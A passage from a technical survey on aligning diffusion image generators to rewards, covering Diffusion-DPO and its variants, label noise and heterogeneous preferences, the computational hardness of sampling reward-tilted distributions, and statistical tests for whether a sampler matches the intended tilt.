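Image datasets rarely meet that assumption. Pick-a-Pic v2, the standard training set, holds 851,293 pairs from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and developers use all of them to tune either model. Li and colleagues report that training SDXL on the preferred images alone lowered its HPSv3 score from 6.66 to 6.01, because many of them came from weaker models. Diffusion-DPO, trained on the same pairs, raised it to 7.16. This fits the theory, since DPO learns from the difference between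 two images and doesn't imitate either. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on the preferred images alone gave an ImageReward of 0.63, while Diffusion-DPO gave 0.31.

Lee, Kim and colleagues argue that the quality of the collected pairs limits how good DPO-tuned generators can get. The exact optimum depends only on the base model and the reward, so it has no such limit. A limit in practice suggests that the pairs contain little information about the images the tuned model would need to produce, so the result depends on how the network generalises.

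When the reference model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a substitute on the preferred answers. This reduces the mismatch but changes the base. In the running example, if the pairs come from the original base, the preferred images are 47 per cent A, 37 per cent B and 16 per cent C. Tilting that distribution at λ = 1 gives 44 per cent C, compared with 34 per cent from tilting the original base.

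### When annotators disagree

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people which image they preferred in one pair from Pick-a-Pic. Eighteen chose the left image, but the dataset records the right one as the winner. If everyone shares the same reward function and chooses with some randomness, such labels are harmless and even necessary, because the share of dissenting labels determines the inferred reward gap between the images.

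Zhang and colleagues then flipped labels at random and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels lowered ImageReward from 0.16 to 0.00, erasing 52 per cent of the gain from training. They take this as a sign that the method is easily disturbed, but an exact learner would lose about as much. A 20 per cent flip turns an 88 per cent preference into a 73 per cent one and shrinks the reward gap from 2 to 0.99. In the running example, flip rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent leave the gaps at roughly three quarters, half and a third of their size. The reported scores imply that the model kept 64, 48 and 32 per cent of its gain at those rates.

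Adaptive-DPO gives less weight to labels that successive versions of the model contradict or score inconsistently. This also sharpens the target, because halving the weight of every minority label doubles the apparent odds and increases a reward gap of 1 to 1.69. The same λ then produces a stronger tilt.

Lasting differences in taste raise a separate problem, because the combined choices of different Bradley–Terry judges generally don't fit a single Bradley–Terry model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting one reward to such a population ranks options by Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers the option to a random alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO produces the same ranking, which depends on the comparison pool even with infinite data. In one of its examples,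 raising a third option's share of the pool from 2 to 4 per cent reverses DPO's ranking of the other two.

Another of their examples has three equally common types of reader. The first gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Starting from equal probabilities, tilting by the average reward at λ = 1 makes a long or a short summary 1.4 times as likely as a medium one. DPO instead makes medium summaries slightly more likely, because they win 50.3 per cent of comparisons with either of the others. Its target reflects almost none of the strong preferences for long or short summaries. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous choices.

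### Changing the loss or the reference

Li and colleagues criticise the logistic loss for image training because its gradient shrinks once the model separates a pair. Their Linear-DPO weights each pair by a clipped linear function of the predicted margin, with a floor that keeps the gradient from vanishing. With exact likelihoods, the logistic loss's shrinking gradient makes the model stop at the reward-tilted distribution, where the gradients from opposite labels cancel. With the linear weight, they cancel at margins of 1.15 and 1.90 for Bradley–Terry gaps of 1 and 2, so the model stays fairly close to that distribution when preferences are moderate. When a preference is unanimous, the floor keeps the margin growing indefinitely.

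The larger change is that the reference becomes a moving average of the model in training. Suppose the reference in each round is a geometric mixture of the original base and the latest model, with share α for the model. Chen and colleagues analyse such loops for language models. Under Bradley–Terry choices, their update converges to the tilt with inverse temperature λ/(1 − α), which gives 66 per cent C in the running example when α = 0.5 and λ = 1. At α = 1 the reference no longer includes the base, and they prove that the model converges to the single best answer. Linear-DPO's average also catches up with the model eventually, so its optimum isn't a tilt of the original base, although a short run may not get close to that optimum. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Linear-DPO reached an ImageReward of 0.81.

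Kawata and colleagues keep the exact DPO loss and add a KL penalty. They write the model as q ∝ p e^(−f) and estimate how the loss changes with f using only samples from the base. Each round reweights the base by the exponential of an average of past gradients, and a network learns the new f. To generate images, they add the gradient of the soft value to the score, computing the soft value with −f in place of λr. The penalty gives the problem a finite optimum even when labels are unanimous, but that optimum is the base tilted by a reward that depends on the optimum itself.

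Their optimisation guarantee is strongest for losses that are convex in the distribution, where the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The DPO loss is not convex in general. For non-convex losses, they prove that successive distributions stop changing and, for one of their two versions of the algorithm, that the gradient of the penalised objective becomes the same for every image, both up to the network's error. The method then approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best distribution. A second theorem bounds the distance between the sampler's output and the target in terms of errors from the score, the correction and the step size. It doesn't require the distribution to be easy for a Langevin chain to explore, but the bound grows with the largest ratio between target and base, so the guarantee weakens as the tilt sharpens. The toy experiment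 used 30,000 samples to estimate the corrections, and the image tests covered 32 × 32 butterflies and head scans, far from the scale of a text-to-image model.

### Diversity after DPO

*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked variety throughout training by the average LPIPS distance between images for the same prompt and the variance of their features in DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Both measures stayed lower under standard DPO than under the paper's variant, APO, which restrains updates more in some directions than in others, and the gap widened as training continued. According to the paper, DPO loses variety because it applies uniform pressure in all directions, which contracts the distribution towards a few high-reward modes.

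The curves don't establish that cause. A model moving correctly towards a sharp tilt would also lose variety, and APO could keep more variety just by moving less far from the base model. Comparing the two methods at equal reward would test the second explanation. Testing the first requires knowing the target λ, which Diffusion-DPO's constant weight no longer specifies.

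## For which rewards can the tilt be sampled efficiently?

Particle samplers, Markov chain corrections and KL-penalised fine-tuning with memoryless noise all reach the tilt in some limit, but they may need a lot of computation to get close to it. Importance sampling, for instance, is exact but can need hundreds of millions of draws. A better algorithm may need less computation, unless the reward itself makes the tilt hard for any algorithm to sample.

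In an idealised setting, complexity theory can separate the rewards that allow efficient sampling from those that don't. The setting assumes that the sampler has the exact score of the base distribution at every noise level and that all images lie within a known distance of the origin. A sampler is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of dimensions, that distance and the required accuracy. Whether such a sampler exists depends on the shape of the reward.

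### A linear reward shifts the denoiser's input

A linear reward is a weighted sum of the image's coordinates, such as average brightness. Write λ r(x_0) = ⟨v, x_0⟩, where v holds the weights multiplied by λ. By Bayes' rule, the clean images that a noisy image may become have the distribution

p(x_0 | x_t) ∝ p(x_0) exp((a_t/σ_t²) ⟨x_t, x_0⟩ − (a_t²/(2σ_t²)) ‖x_0‖²).

The noisy image appears only in a term that is linear in x_0. The tilt multiplies this distribution by exp(⟨v, x_0⟩), which is also linear in x_0, so it has the same effect as moving x_t. Matching the two terms gives

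E_λ[x_0 | x_t] = E[x_0 | x_t + (σ_t²/a_t) v].

The tilted model's prediction of the clean image is the base model's prediction at a shifted input. The corresponding score is v/a_t + s_t(x_t + (σ_t²/a_t) v).

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) uses this identity to prove that linear tilts always have an efficient sampler. Each step takes one network evaluation, as in ordinary sampling, and the method needs no particles, reward gradients or training.

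In an earlier example, the base distribution put half its probability on −1 and half on +1, and the reward was r = x_0. The base denoiser is tanh(u) with u = a_t x_t/σ_t². Shifting the input adds λ to u, which gives tanh(u + λ). This is the exact denoiser for the tilted distribution, which the plug-in estimate did not match.

### The first steps leave the training data

The shift (σ_t²/a_t) v grows without limit as a_t goes to zero, and a sampler starts where a_t is close to zero. In the two-point example at λ = 3, noisy inputs have a standard deviation of 1 at every noise level. The shift is 0.6 at a_t = 0.9, 4.5 at a_t = 0.5 and 60 at a_t = 0.05. At a_t = 0.05, the network has trained almost entirely on inputs between −3 and 3, where the correct output is close to zero. The tilted sampler needs the output at 60, where the correct value is close to 1.

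A perfect denoiser would be accurate on any input, but a trained network's errors are small on average over the inputs that the base model produces. A tilted sampler may spend much of its run on other inputs, where the network has to extrapolate. Moitra and colleagues assume exact scores in their analysis and list this problem among the open ones.

### Convex rewards of a few features

Linear tilts can also help sample from tilts by other rewards. Suppose λr = |y| for a feature y = ⟨ℓ, x_0⟩, so that the reward favours images with extreme values of the feature in either direction. Since e^|y| is at most e^y + e^(−y), a sampler can proceed as follows.

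1. Estimate how much total weight each of the linear tilts by y and −y carries, and choose one of the two in proportion.
2. Draw an image from the chosen tilt with the shifted denoiser.
3. Accept the image with probability e^|y| / (e^y + e^(−y)), and start again if it fails.

The accepted images follow the tilt by |y| exactly, and the acceptance probability is never below one half.

For a convex quadratic, λr = y²/2, an old identity from physics, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform, makes the rejection step unnecessary:

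exp(y²/2) = E[exp(z y)], with z drawn from N(0, 1).

The quadratic tilt is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, one for each value of z, with weights proportional to exp(−z²/2) Z(z), where Z(z) is the average of exp(z y) under the base distribution. Moitra and colleagues estimate Z at each point of a grid over z, pick a grid point with probability proportional to its weight, and draw from that point's linear tilt. Estimating Z(z) directly from base samples could take exponentially many of them, so they move from 0 to z in small steps and estimate the change in Z at each step from samples of the previous tilt.

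Alternating between drawing an image given z and drawing z given the image would be simpler, but the chain stays in one cluster if the base has two distant ones. A positive z leads to images from one cluster, and those images make z positive again.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features. For features of size at most 3 and an error of 0.1, the settings in the proof require about 32,000 points for one feature and about a billion for two. A practical version could use a much coarser grid, but the growth would still be exponential.

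*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, a later paper by Moitra and colleagues, extends the result to every convex reward of k features that has a bounded slope. A convex function lies above all its tangents, so the maximum of enough tangents approximates it from below. The sum of their exponentials, scaled up by a factor of e, is then an upper bound that the sampler can draw from and correct by rejection, as with |y|. If λr changes by at most L per unit of feature and the features lie within a distance R of zero, the construction needs at most (1 + 4LR)^k tangents. For L = 1 and R = 5, this is 21 for one feature, 9,261 for three and about 17 trillion for ten. Since L is proportional to λ, a stronger tilt also takes more computation, but the increase is only polynomial when k is fixed.

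The construction can't work for concave rewards such as −y², because the logarithm of any mixture of exponentials of linear functions is convex.

### One concave direction is enough to make it hard

Moitra and colleagues prove that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no algorithm can sample, even approximately, from the tilt for every base distribution and every concave reward of the form −⟨w, x_0⟩² in time polynomial in the dimension and the size of the images. If NP were contained in BPP, randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is very unlikely.

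The proof turns the partition problem, which is known to be hard, into a sampling task. The problem is to decide whether d whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Under the base distribution, each of the d entries of x_0 is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its sign assigns one number to a group. The score of this base is easy to compute because the entries are independent. If w is the vector of the numbers, ⟨w, x_0⟩ is the difference between the two sums, and the reward −⟨w, x_0⟩² is highest when the sums are equal.

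With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, two of the 16 strings have a difference of zero, since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. Every other string has a difference of at least 2, and at λ = d + 5 = 9 the tilt multiplies its odds by at most e^(−36), so one sample almost certainly gives an equal split. For any list that has an equal split, the tilt at λ = d + 5 puts at least 99.5 per cent of its probability on such splits. An approximate sample, rounded to signs, still gives one at least nine times in ten.

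Convexity doesn't make sampling efficient when the reward varies along many directions. Suppose the base distribution assigns each node of a network to one of two groups by an independent coin flip. A convex quadratic reward can then count the links between the groups. Samples from a strong tilt concentrate on the divisions that cut the most links, and finding such a division is another hard problem.

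Yet the tilt is easy to sample for some concave quadratic rewards. If λr = ⟨v, x_0⟩ − (γ/2)‖x_0‖², the reward has the same form as the exponent in p(x_0 | x_t), so the tilted denoiser is the base denoiser at a shifted input and a lower noise level. With the rescaled input x̃ = a_t x_t/σ_t² and the signal-to-noise ratio τ = a_t²/σ_t², the base denoiser's arguments change from (x̃, τ) to (x̃ + v, τ + γ). Rewards for closeness to a reference image have this form if they weight all directions equally. A reward that constrains only one direction would need a denoiser for noise that is weaker in that direction, but a standard generator learns to remove only noise of equal strength in all directions.

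### Do image rewards resemble the hard cases?

The hard instances are very different from a preference model scoring a photograph. The base is a set of coin flips, and the weights have to be enormous because, with small weights, a table of reachable sums solves the partition problem quickly. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the magnitude of the reward's coefficients, although Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists. Their result for convex rewards in many directions does exclude such an algorithm. They also cite earlier work in which particular structure in the base or the reward allows efficient sampling.

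Mild tilts can be sampled efficiently whatever the reward's shape. A sampler can draw images from the base and accept each with probability exp(λ(r − r_max)), where r_max is the highest reward. The expected number of draws per accepted image is exp(λ r_max)/Z_λ. This is about nine in the running example at λ = 3, but about 2^99 in the partition problem with 100 numbers and a single equal split.

Developers often use much stronger tilts, though. In the trust-region experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, λ was 20 and rewards for one prompt varied by about half a point. If those rewards follow a normal distribution, the tilt lies about 50 nats from the base, which makes simple rejection sampling impractical. The positive theorems don't cover this case either, because a preference model is a deep network that is neither convex nor a function of a few linear features. It is therefore unknown whether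 the strong tilts used in practice are hard to sample.

### Moving images instead of reweighting them

The choice of distance between distributions matters as much as the reward. The squared Wasserstein distance W_2²(q, p) is the smallest average squared distance over which one has to move the images of p to turn them into those of q. Replacing the KL penalty by it gives the objective

E_q[r(x_0)] − (1/λ) W_2²(q, p).

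Each base image y can now be treated separately. The optimum moves it to the point x that maximises r(x) − (1/λ)‖x − y‖². If the reward is concave, this is a convex optimisation problem with fast solvers, so the rewards that make the KL tilt intractable become easy. A reward that depends on only a few features is also easy, convex or not, because a solver can search over those features. Convex quadratic rewards in many directions remain hard, at least when the distance is capped rather than penalised.

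Moitra and colleagues illustrate the difference with a base made of two equal bumps at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward r = −0.15(x − 2)². They use a penalty weight 1/λ of 1 for KL and 0.15 for the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein optimum then sends each point y to 1 + y/2. The table shows the result for each bump.

| Distribution | Left bump | Right bump | Mean reward |
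|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% at −2, s.d. 0.70 | 50% at 2, s.d. 0.70 | −1.27 |
| KL tilt | 11% at −1.49, s.d. 0.65 | 89% at 2, s.d. 0.65 | −0.26 |
| Wasserstein optimum | 50% at 0, s.d. 0.35 | 50% at 2, s.d. 0.35 | −0.32 |

The mean rewards are similar, but the KL tilt raises the reward by making the left bump rarer, while the Wasserstein optimum keeps each bump's share of the probability and halves every distance between points. Half of its samples lie around 0, where the base density is a thirtieth of its peak. For images, a point midway between two kinds of picture is more likely to be a blend of the two than a good picture of either. The Wasserstein optimum is easier to compute, but it loses the KL tilt's guarantee that every output is something the base model could produce.

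### Linear tilts on images

Rewards that are a weighted sum of pixels are rarely useful, but some useful rewards are a weighted sum of the coordinates of an image's embedding. One is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a learned measure of visual appeal, which uses the image's CLIP embedding scaled to length one. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, train one network on ImageNet to denoise an image and its embedding together, with separate noise levels. To tilt, the sampler shifts only the embedding's input. This changes the image too, because the network has learned which images go with which embeddings.

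The fixed length of the embeddings also helps with the first steps. The term −(γ/2)‖x_0‖², applied to the embedding, is the same for every image, so adding it leaves the target unchanged but moves the query to a lower noise level. At pure noise, the network then receives a finite input instead of an infinite shift.

Karczewski and colleagues generated 64 images for each of 24 classes. The table compares methods at about the same aesthetic score. MUSIQ is another learned measure of appeal, but it doesn't use CLIP. In this comparison, Feynman–Kac steering scores its particles by the predicted embedding.

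| Method | Aesthetic score | MUSIQ | GPU-seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untilted model | 4.71 | 4.18 | 0.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 5.41 | 4.63 | 5.0 |
| Plug-in guidance | 5.47 | 4.36 | 3.8 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 16 particles | 5.46 | 4.66 | 4.8 |
| Shifted denoiser | 5.37 | 4.73 | 0.3 |

Up to this strength, the shifted sampler agreed with reweighted samples from the untilted model in aesthetic score and in the share of images that resemble real photographs of their class. Plug-in guidance kept more diversity at the same score. At stronger tilts, the shifted sampler's images were less realistic than those from Feynman–Kac steering, and reweighting is too unreliable there to tell whether samples from the exact tilt would be too.

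In theory the choice of γ makes no difference, but because the network has errors, different values gave visibly different images. The scores of the generated embeddings followed the exact tilt for γ between 0.03 and 0.1 and overshot it outside that range. Karczewski and colleagues used 0.01, which they chose by inspecting samples. At the same aesthetic score, values above 0.01 produced fewer images of the requested class.

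The method also works on Kandinsky 2.2 without retraining, although the images changed abruptly as the strength increased. Kandinsky 2.2 is a text-to-image model that first generates an embedding and then decodes it into an image.

Other rewards need a linear approximation. Karczewski and colleagues prove that if the reward and its approximation are jointly normal under the base distribution, the KL divergence between their tilts is (1 − R²) times the divergence between the base and the intended tilt, where R² is the share of the reward's variance that the approximation explains. If R² is 0.8 and the divergence between the base and the intended tilt is 6 nats, the divergence between the tilts is 1.2 nats.

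McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, avoid the approximation for rewards that take only two values. They write each data point as a string of +1s and −1s and append the reward as one more coordinate, which makes the tilt linear. They randomly rescale the coordinates in training, so that the reward coordinate is often much larger than the rest, to prepare the network for shifted inputs. Because all the strings have the same length, each rescaled input corresponds to an ordinary one at a different noise level, so the network still learns the right denoiser.

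The tests are small. On 4 × 4 Sudoku grids, the network found 287 of the 288 valid solutions but favoured some over others, while a sampler with the exact denoiser sampled all of them evenly. On MNIST digits, the outcome depended on how the sampler fed the network's earlier predictions back into it. When the sampler recomputed the prediction at each step, it produced the requested digit at the exact rate for weak tilts. When it reused the previous step's prediction, it produced the digit 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 45.9 per cent under the exact tilt.

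Appending the reward doesn't avoid the hardness result, because the network has to learn how the reward depends on a half-noised string. In the partition problem, the score of the extended distribution would no longer be easy to compute. Training also needs examples that receive the reward. McDonald and Bartlett made 5 per cent of their Sudoku training grids valid, whereas random coin flips would almost never split a long list equally.

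## How can one test whether a sampler matches the tilt?

Nobody can compute p_λ(x_0) for a real generator, because the base density and Z_λ are both intractable. Papers therefore usually report a sampler's mean reward, FID and a diversity score such as LPIPS. Samplers with quite different outputs can score nearly the same on all three.

### Scores that different distributions share

In the running example, best-of-8 and the tilt at λ = 1.91 have the same mean reward, 1.55. Suppose that images of the same kind are identical and that any two images of different kinds are the same perceptual distance apart. The average LPIPS distance is then proportional to the chance that two images differ in kind, which is 0.504 for best-of-8 and 0.511 for the tilt. A few hundred images could not distinguish the two by mean reward or by average LPIPS distance. Yet kind A makes up 1.7 per cent of the images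 from best-of-8 and 8.3 per cent of those from the tilt.

FID reduces each set of images to the mean and covariance of its features in a vision network and compares only those. In one dimension, a set split evenly between −1 and +1 has the same mean (0) and variance (1) as a set that follows N(0, 1), so the distance between them is zero. Papers also tend to compute FID against real photographs, which are not samples from the tilt.

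Mean reward can still rule out a sampler. Each λ has one correct mean reward, and a sampler whose mean reward is higher or lower does not match the target. *Uniform Race* (2026) makes the same point about language models. It compares four approximate rejection samplers on maths problems by their total variation distance from the same target. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The paper also reports accuracy, but the target can be less accurate than the base model, so a more faithful sampler may score worse.

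The total variation distance between two distributions is at least the difference in the probability they give to any single event. Best-of-4 produces B 52.7 per cent of the time, and the tilt with the same mean reward, at λ = 1.25, produces it 36.5 per cent of the time, so the distance between them is at least 0.16.

### What a tilt leaves unchanged

The tilt multiplies the probability of every image with reward ρ by the same factor, exp(λρ)/Z_λ. Two properties follow. Write p(ρ) for the density of rewards among base images and p_λ(ρ) for the density under the tilt. Then

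log [p_λ(ρ) / p(ρ)] = λρ − log Z_λ,

so the log ratio of the two reward histograms is a straight line with slope λ. And among images of equal reward, the tilt keeps the base proportions:

p_λ(x_0 | ρ) = p(x_0 | ρ).

Any distribution with both properties is the tilt, since multiplying the two densities gives p_λ(x_0).

Shirts (2012), in *Simple quantitative tests to validate sampling from thermodynamic ensembles*, uses the same straight line to check molecular simulations, with energy in place of negative reward. The number of states at each energy is unknown, but it cancels in the ratio of two histograms taken at different temperatures. Shirts warns that the check is necessary but not sufficient, because it does not show whether the simulation visits states of equal energy equally often. The extension to images of equal reward and the formula below are derived from the definition of the tilt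 and do not come from a published test.

For a sampler with output distribution q, the chain rule for KL divergence gives

KL(q ‖ p_λ) = KL(q(ρ) ‖ p_λ(ρ)) + E_{ρ∼q}[KL(q(x_0 | ρ) ‖ p(x_0 | ρ))].

The first term is the reward-level error, which is zero when the histogram test gives the right line. The second is the within-band error, the average mismatch among images of equal reward. Neither term can be negative, so an error in one cannot cancel an error in the other.

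The table applies the formula to three distributions with nearly the same mean reward. For the last row, suppose that half of all B images face left and half face right, and that the sampler no longer produces the ones that face right.

| Distribution | Slope from A to B | Slope from B to C | Reward-level error (nats) | Within-band error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt at λ = 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
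| Best-of-4 | 2.09 | 0.67 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Tilt at λ = 1.25, right-facing B missing | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.253 |

Best-of-n chooses by reward alone, so its within-band error is always zero. All of its error comes from the plot of log density ratio against reward, which is curved instead of straight. With normally distributed rewards, the slope for best-of-4 falls from 4.6 per standard deviation of reward at one standard deviation below the mean to 2.4 at the mean and 0.9 at one standard deviation above. A sampler that loses half of one kind of image has a reward histogram that matches the target's exactly, but it is more than four times as far from the target as best-of-4.

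### Fitting the line

Shirts sorts the energies into perhaps 20 to 40 bins, assigns an error of √(f(1 − f)/n) to the fraction f of the n samples in each bin, and fits a line by weighted least squares. Shirts also gives a maximum-likelihood fit that needs no bins. For images, this fit amounts to logistic regression. The tester pools equal numbers of images from the sampler and the base, then fits the log odds that an image came from the sampler as a linear function of its reward. If the tilt is exact, the fitted slope approaches λ and the intercept approaches −log Z_λ.

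This test requires only reward scores, and fairly few of them. In the table, the two slopes for best-of-4 differ by 1.42. With 100 images from each source, the standard error of that difference is about 0.66, so the bend is only just detectable. With 1,000 images from each, the standard error is 0.21.

A straight line with an unexpected slope still gives the λ that a method reached. This is useful for several methods that normalise rewards or tune their penalties by hand and have no nominal λ. If the line bends, the output is not a tilt at any λ.

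The fit has to treat each prompt separately, because each prompt has its own Z_λ. Suppose one prompt always yields images of reward 0 and another always yields images of reward 2. An exact tilt changes neither prompt's distribution, so a histogram that pools the two prompts has slope zero. Fitting a separate intercept for each prompt and one slope for all prompts solves this.

Every real sampler fails a test like this if it is run on enough images. Merz and Shirts (2018) packaged tests of this kind as software in *Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations*, and the developers of GROMACS, a widely used molecular simulator, run a set of them before each major release. Merz and Shirts note that a temperature error of half a degree may pass a standard test with 1,000 samples and fail it decisively with 10,000. Shirts adds that the number of standard deviations measures how certain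 an error is, not how large it is. For an image sampler, the fitted slope with its error bar is therefore more useful than a pass-or-fail result.

### Comparing images of equal reward

The within-band error is harder to measure because images have no simple histogram. One way is to train a classifier on both the reward and the image's features to predict whether an image came from the sampler or the base. If the sampler matches the tilt, the best possible log odds are λ r(x_0) − log Z_λ, so the features don't improve the prediction once the classifier has the reward. Any improvement over the reward-only regression on held-out images is evidence against a match. In the example, the direction a B image faces would produce such an improvement.

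Keeping the reward in the regression also avoids a problem with sorting images into reward bands. Even within a band of width 0.1, an exact tilt with λ = 20 weights images at the top e² (about 7) times as heavily as images at the bottom.

Merz and Shirts recommend a related check on subsets. In a badly configured simulation, some motions can be too hot and others too cold while the total energy looks right. For images, the tester can restrict both samples to a recognisable kind, such as outdoor scenes, and plot the log ratio of the counts at each reward level, with each count divided by the size of its whole sample. The points for every kind should fall on the same line. If the sampler produces too few images of one kind, the points for that kind will lie below the line.

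A classifier can only detect differences that its features capture, and a small test set may miss a rare loss. Failing to find a difference therefore does not put an upper limit on the within-band error.

### Reference samples from the base

Exact samples from the tilt would make every comparison easier. The rejection sampler from the previous section can produce them, but *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) notes that it often accepts too few samples to be practical. Rejection sampling also needs an upper bound on the reward, which is unknown for many reward networks, and using the highest reward seen so far instead makes the samples inexact.

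Importance weighting does not require a bound on the reward. It keeps every base image and gives it weight exp(λr). For a large number of draws, the effective sample size is the number of draws times Z_λ² / Z_{2λ}. If the rewards for a prompt are normal with standard deviation s, this factor is exp(−λ²s²), and the KL divergence of the tilt from the base is λ²s²/2 nats.

| λs | KL to base (nats) | Effective fraction of draws | Draws for an effective size of 100 |
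|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 270 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8% | 5,500 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.012% | 810,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.00001% | 890 million |

The method goes from easy to impractical when λ changes by a factor of four. At one image per second, generating the images for the third row takes more than nine days for a single prompt.

A reference set can have a large estimated effective sample size and still miss rare images to which the tilt gives high probability. If the running example includes a fourth kind of image, D, with probability one in a million and reward 6, the tilt at λ = 3 gives D 58 per cent of the probability. A set of 10,000 base images contains no D 99 per cent of the time. Its estimated effective sample size is then about 1,350, or 13.5 per cent of the set, though the true fraction is about three in a million. A tester who used that set as the reference would reject a correct sampler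 for producing too much D.

When the sampler's rewards no longer overlap those of the base, one can compare two runs of the sampler at neighbouring inverse temperatures λ_1 and λ_2, as Shirts does with two temperatures. The log ratio of their reward histograms should have slope λ_2 − λ_1. Shirts advises a moderate gap, since the rewards don't overlap if the runs are too far apart, and runs at the same λ give no information. Ten steps with (λ_2 − λ_1)s = 1 would connect the base to a tilt at λs = 10. But if both runs miss the same images, their comparison can still give the correct slope. Only a chain of comparisons that starts at the base can reveal that images are missing, and even that may fail if the loss at each step is smaller than the noise.

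### Bounds from the normalising constant

A known Z_λ would turn the comparison into a single number. Rearranging the identity from the first section gives

KL(q ‖ p_λ) = log Z_λ − λ E_q[r] + KL(q ‖ p).

The mean reward is easy to measure. KL(q ‖ p) is at most log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, and for a fine-tuned model it is at most the KL divergence between sampling paths. Combining these with an upper bound on log Z_λ gives an upper bound on the sampler's distance from the tilt.

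The simplest such bound is λ r_max, which is usually very loose. A better one comes from the derivative of log Z_λ with respect to λ, which is the tilt's mean reward and never falls as λ grows. Summing each step in λ times the mean reward at its lower end gives a lower bound on log Z_λ, and using the upper ends gives an upper bound. In the running example, the mean rewards at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.50, 0.76 and 1.06, so log Z_1 lies between 0.63 and 0.91, and its true value is 0.77. The first section described a method that aims for λ = 1 and produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Its distance from the tilt is between 0.32 and 0.60 nats according to these bounds, and the exact distance is 0.45.

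The mean rewards have to come from samples of the tilt, which reweighting supplies only while λ is small. Estimating Z_λ by the average importance weight is riskier. The average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average, which makes samplers look closer to the tilt than they are. In the example with D, a typical set of 10,000 images gives an estimate of about 47 for Z_3, while the true value is 113.

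### Published tests with known answers

Mixtures of Gaussians remove most of these difficulties because their tilts have formulas. Lee and colleagues place three equally likely clusters with unit variance at the corners of a triangle, at (3, −√3), (−3, −√3) and (0, 2√3), and use the reward r = x/2 + 3, where x is the horizontal coordinate, at λ = 1. The exact tilt moves every cluster half a unit to the right and changes their shares to 79, 4 and 17 per cent. Lee and colleagues use the known scores to measure, one noise level at a time, the error in the estimated reward gradients that fine-tuning methods learn from. They don't measure the distribution of finished samples, and small gradient errors can accumulate over a run. In the Gaussian guidance example, a score at most 11 per cent too strong left the deterministic sampler's output with a quarter less variance than the target.

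This mixture is also a mild test, because its tilt is 0.60 nats from the base and reweighting base draws would give an effective sample size of 40 per cent of the number drawn.

Jain and colleagues compare samples directly, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a similarity function k,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution and y and y′ from the other. With a suitable k, it is zero only if the distributions are the same. It needs samples from the target but no densities. One of their two-dimensional tests has eight equally likely clusters, with a reward that favours each cluster over the previous one by a factor of e^1.5. The other is a checkerboard whose reward falls with the squared distance from the centre. After a million network evaluations, their tree sampler was closer to the target than guidance and the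 particle samplers, and the two methods with the strongest reliance on reward gradients needed clipping to remain stable.

MMD depends on squared differences in probability, so it barely increases when a sampler loses a rare kind of image. If the kernel k is 1 for images of the same kind and 0 otherwise, best-of-4 has an MMD² of 0.039 from the tilt at λ = 1.25. A sampler that matches the tilt at λ = 3 but never produces A has an MMD² of 0.0003. In the eight-cluster test, if the reward's clusters coincide with the base's, the tilt puts 78 per cent of its samples in one cluster and about one in 47,000 in the rarest, so the test cannot show whether a sampler keeps all eight.

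On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Jain and colleagues tried to sample the images that a classifier assigns to a given class. They computed FID and CMMD, which is the MMD between CLIP features. Lower is better in every column.

| Sampler | MNIST digits, FID | MNIST digits, CMMD | MNIST even or odd, CMMD | CIFAR-10, CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in guidance | 0.359 | 0.441 | 0.293 | 2.609 |
| TDS | 0.087 | 0.463 | 0.250 | 2.675 |
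| FK steering | 0.060 | 0.177 | 0.123 | 1.409 |
| DAS | 0.039 | 0.179 | 0.079 | 0.822 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.036 | 0.745 |

The tree sampler has the best FID and CMMD throughout, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the other samplers depends on the distance used. On single digits, TDS is far ahead of plug-in guidance by FID but slightly behind it by CMMD. Both distances use dataset images as the reference.

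Rejection sampling could have provided exact reference samples here. The reward is a log probability, so it is at most 0, and rejection sampling accepts each base image with the probability that the classifier gives to the class. If the generator produces the ten classes about equally often, it accepts one image in ten. At 50 steps per image, a million evaluations would yield about 2,000 exact samples of a CIFAR-10 class. For even or odd digits, half that budget would yield the 5,000 images that Jain and colleagues scored. Plain rejection sampling is a strong baseline for these tests, but their comparison does not include it. It works well because the targets are close to the base distribution, which also makes the tests easy. A class with a tenth of the base's probability is at most log 10 = 2.3 nats away, and methods that do well at that distance may still fail on the much stronger tilts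 that developers use.

### Large text-to-image models

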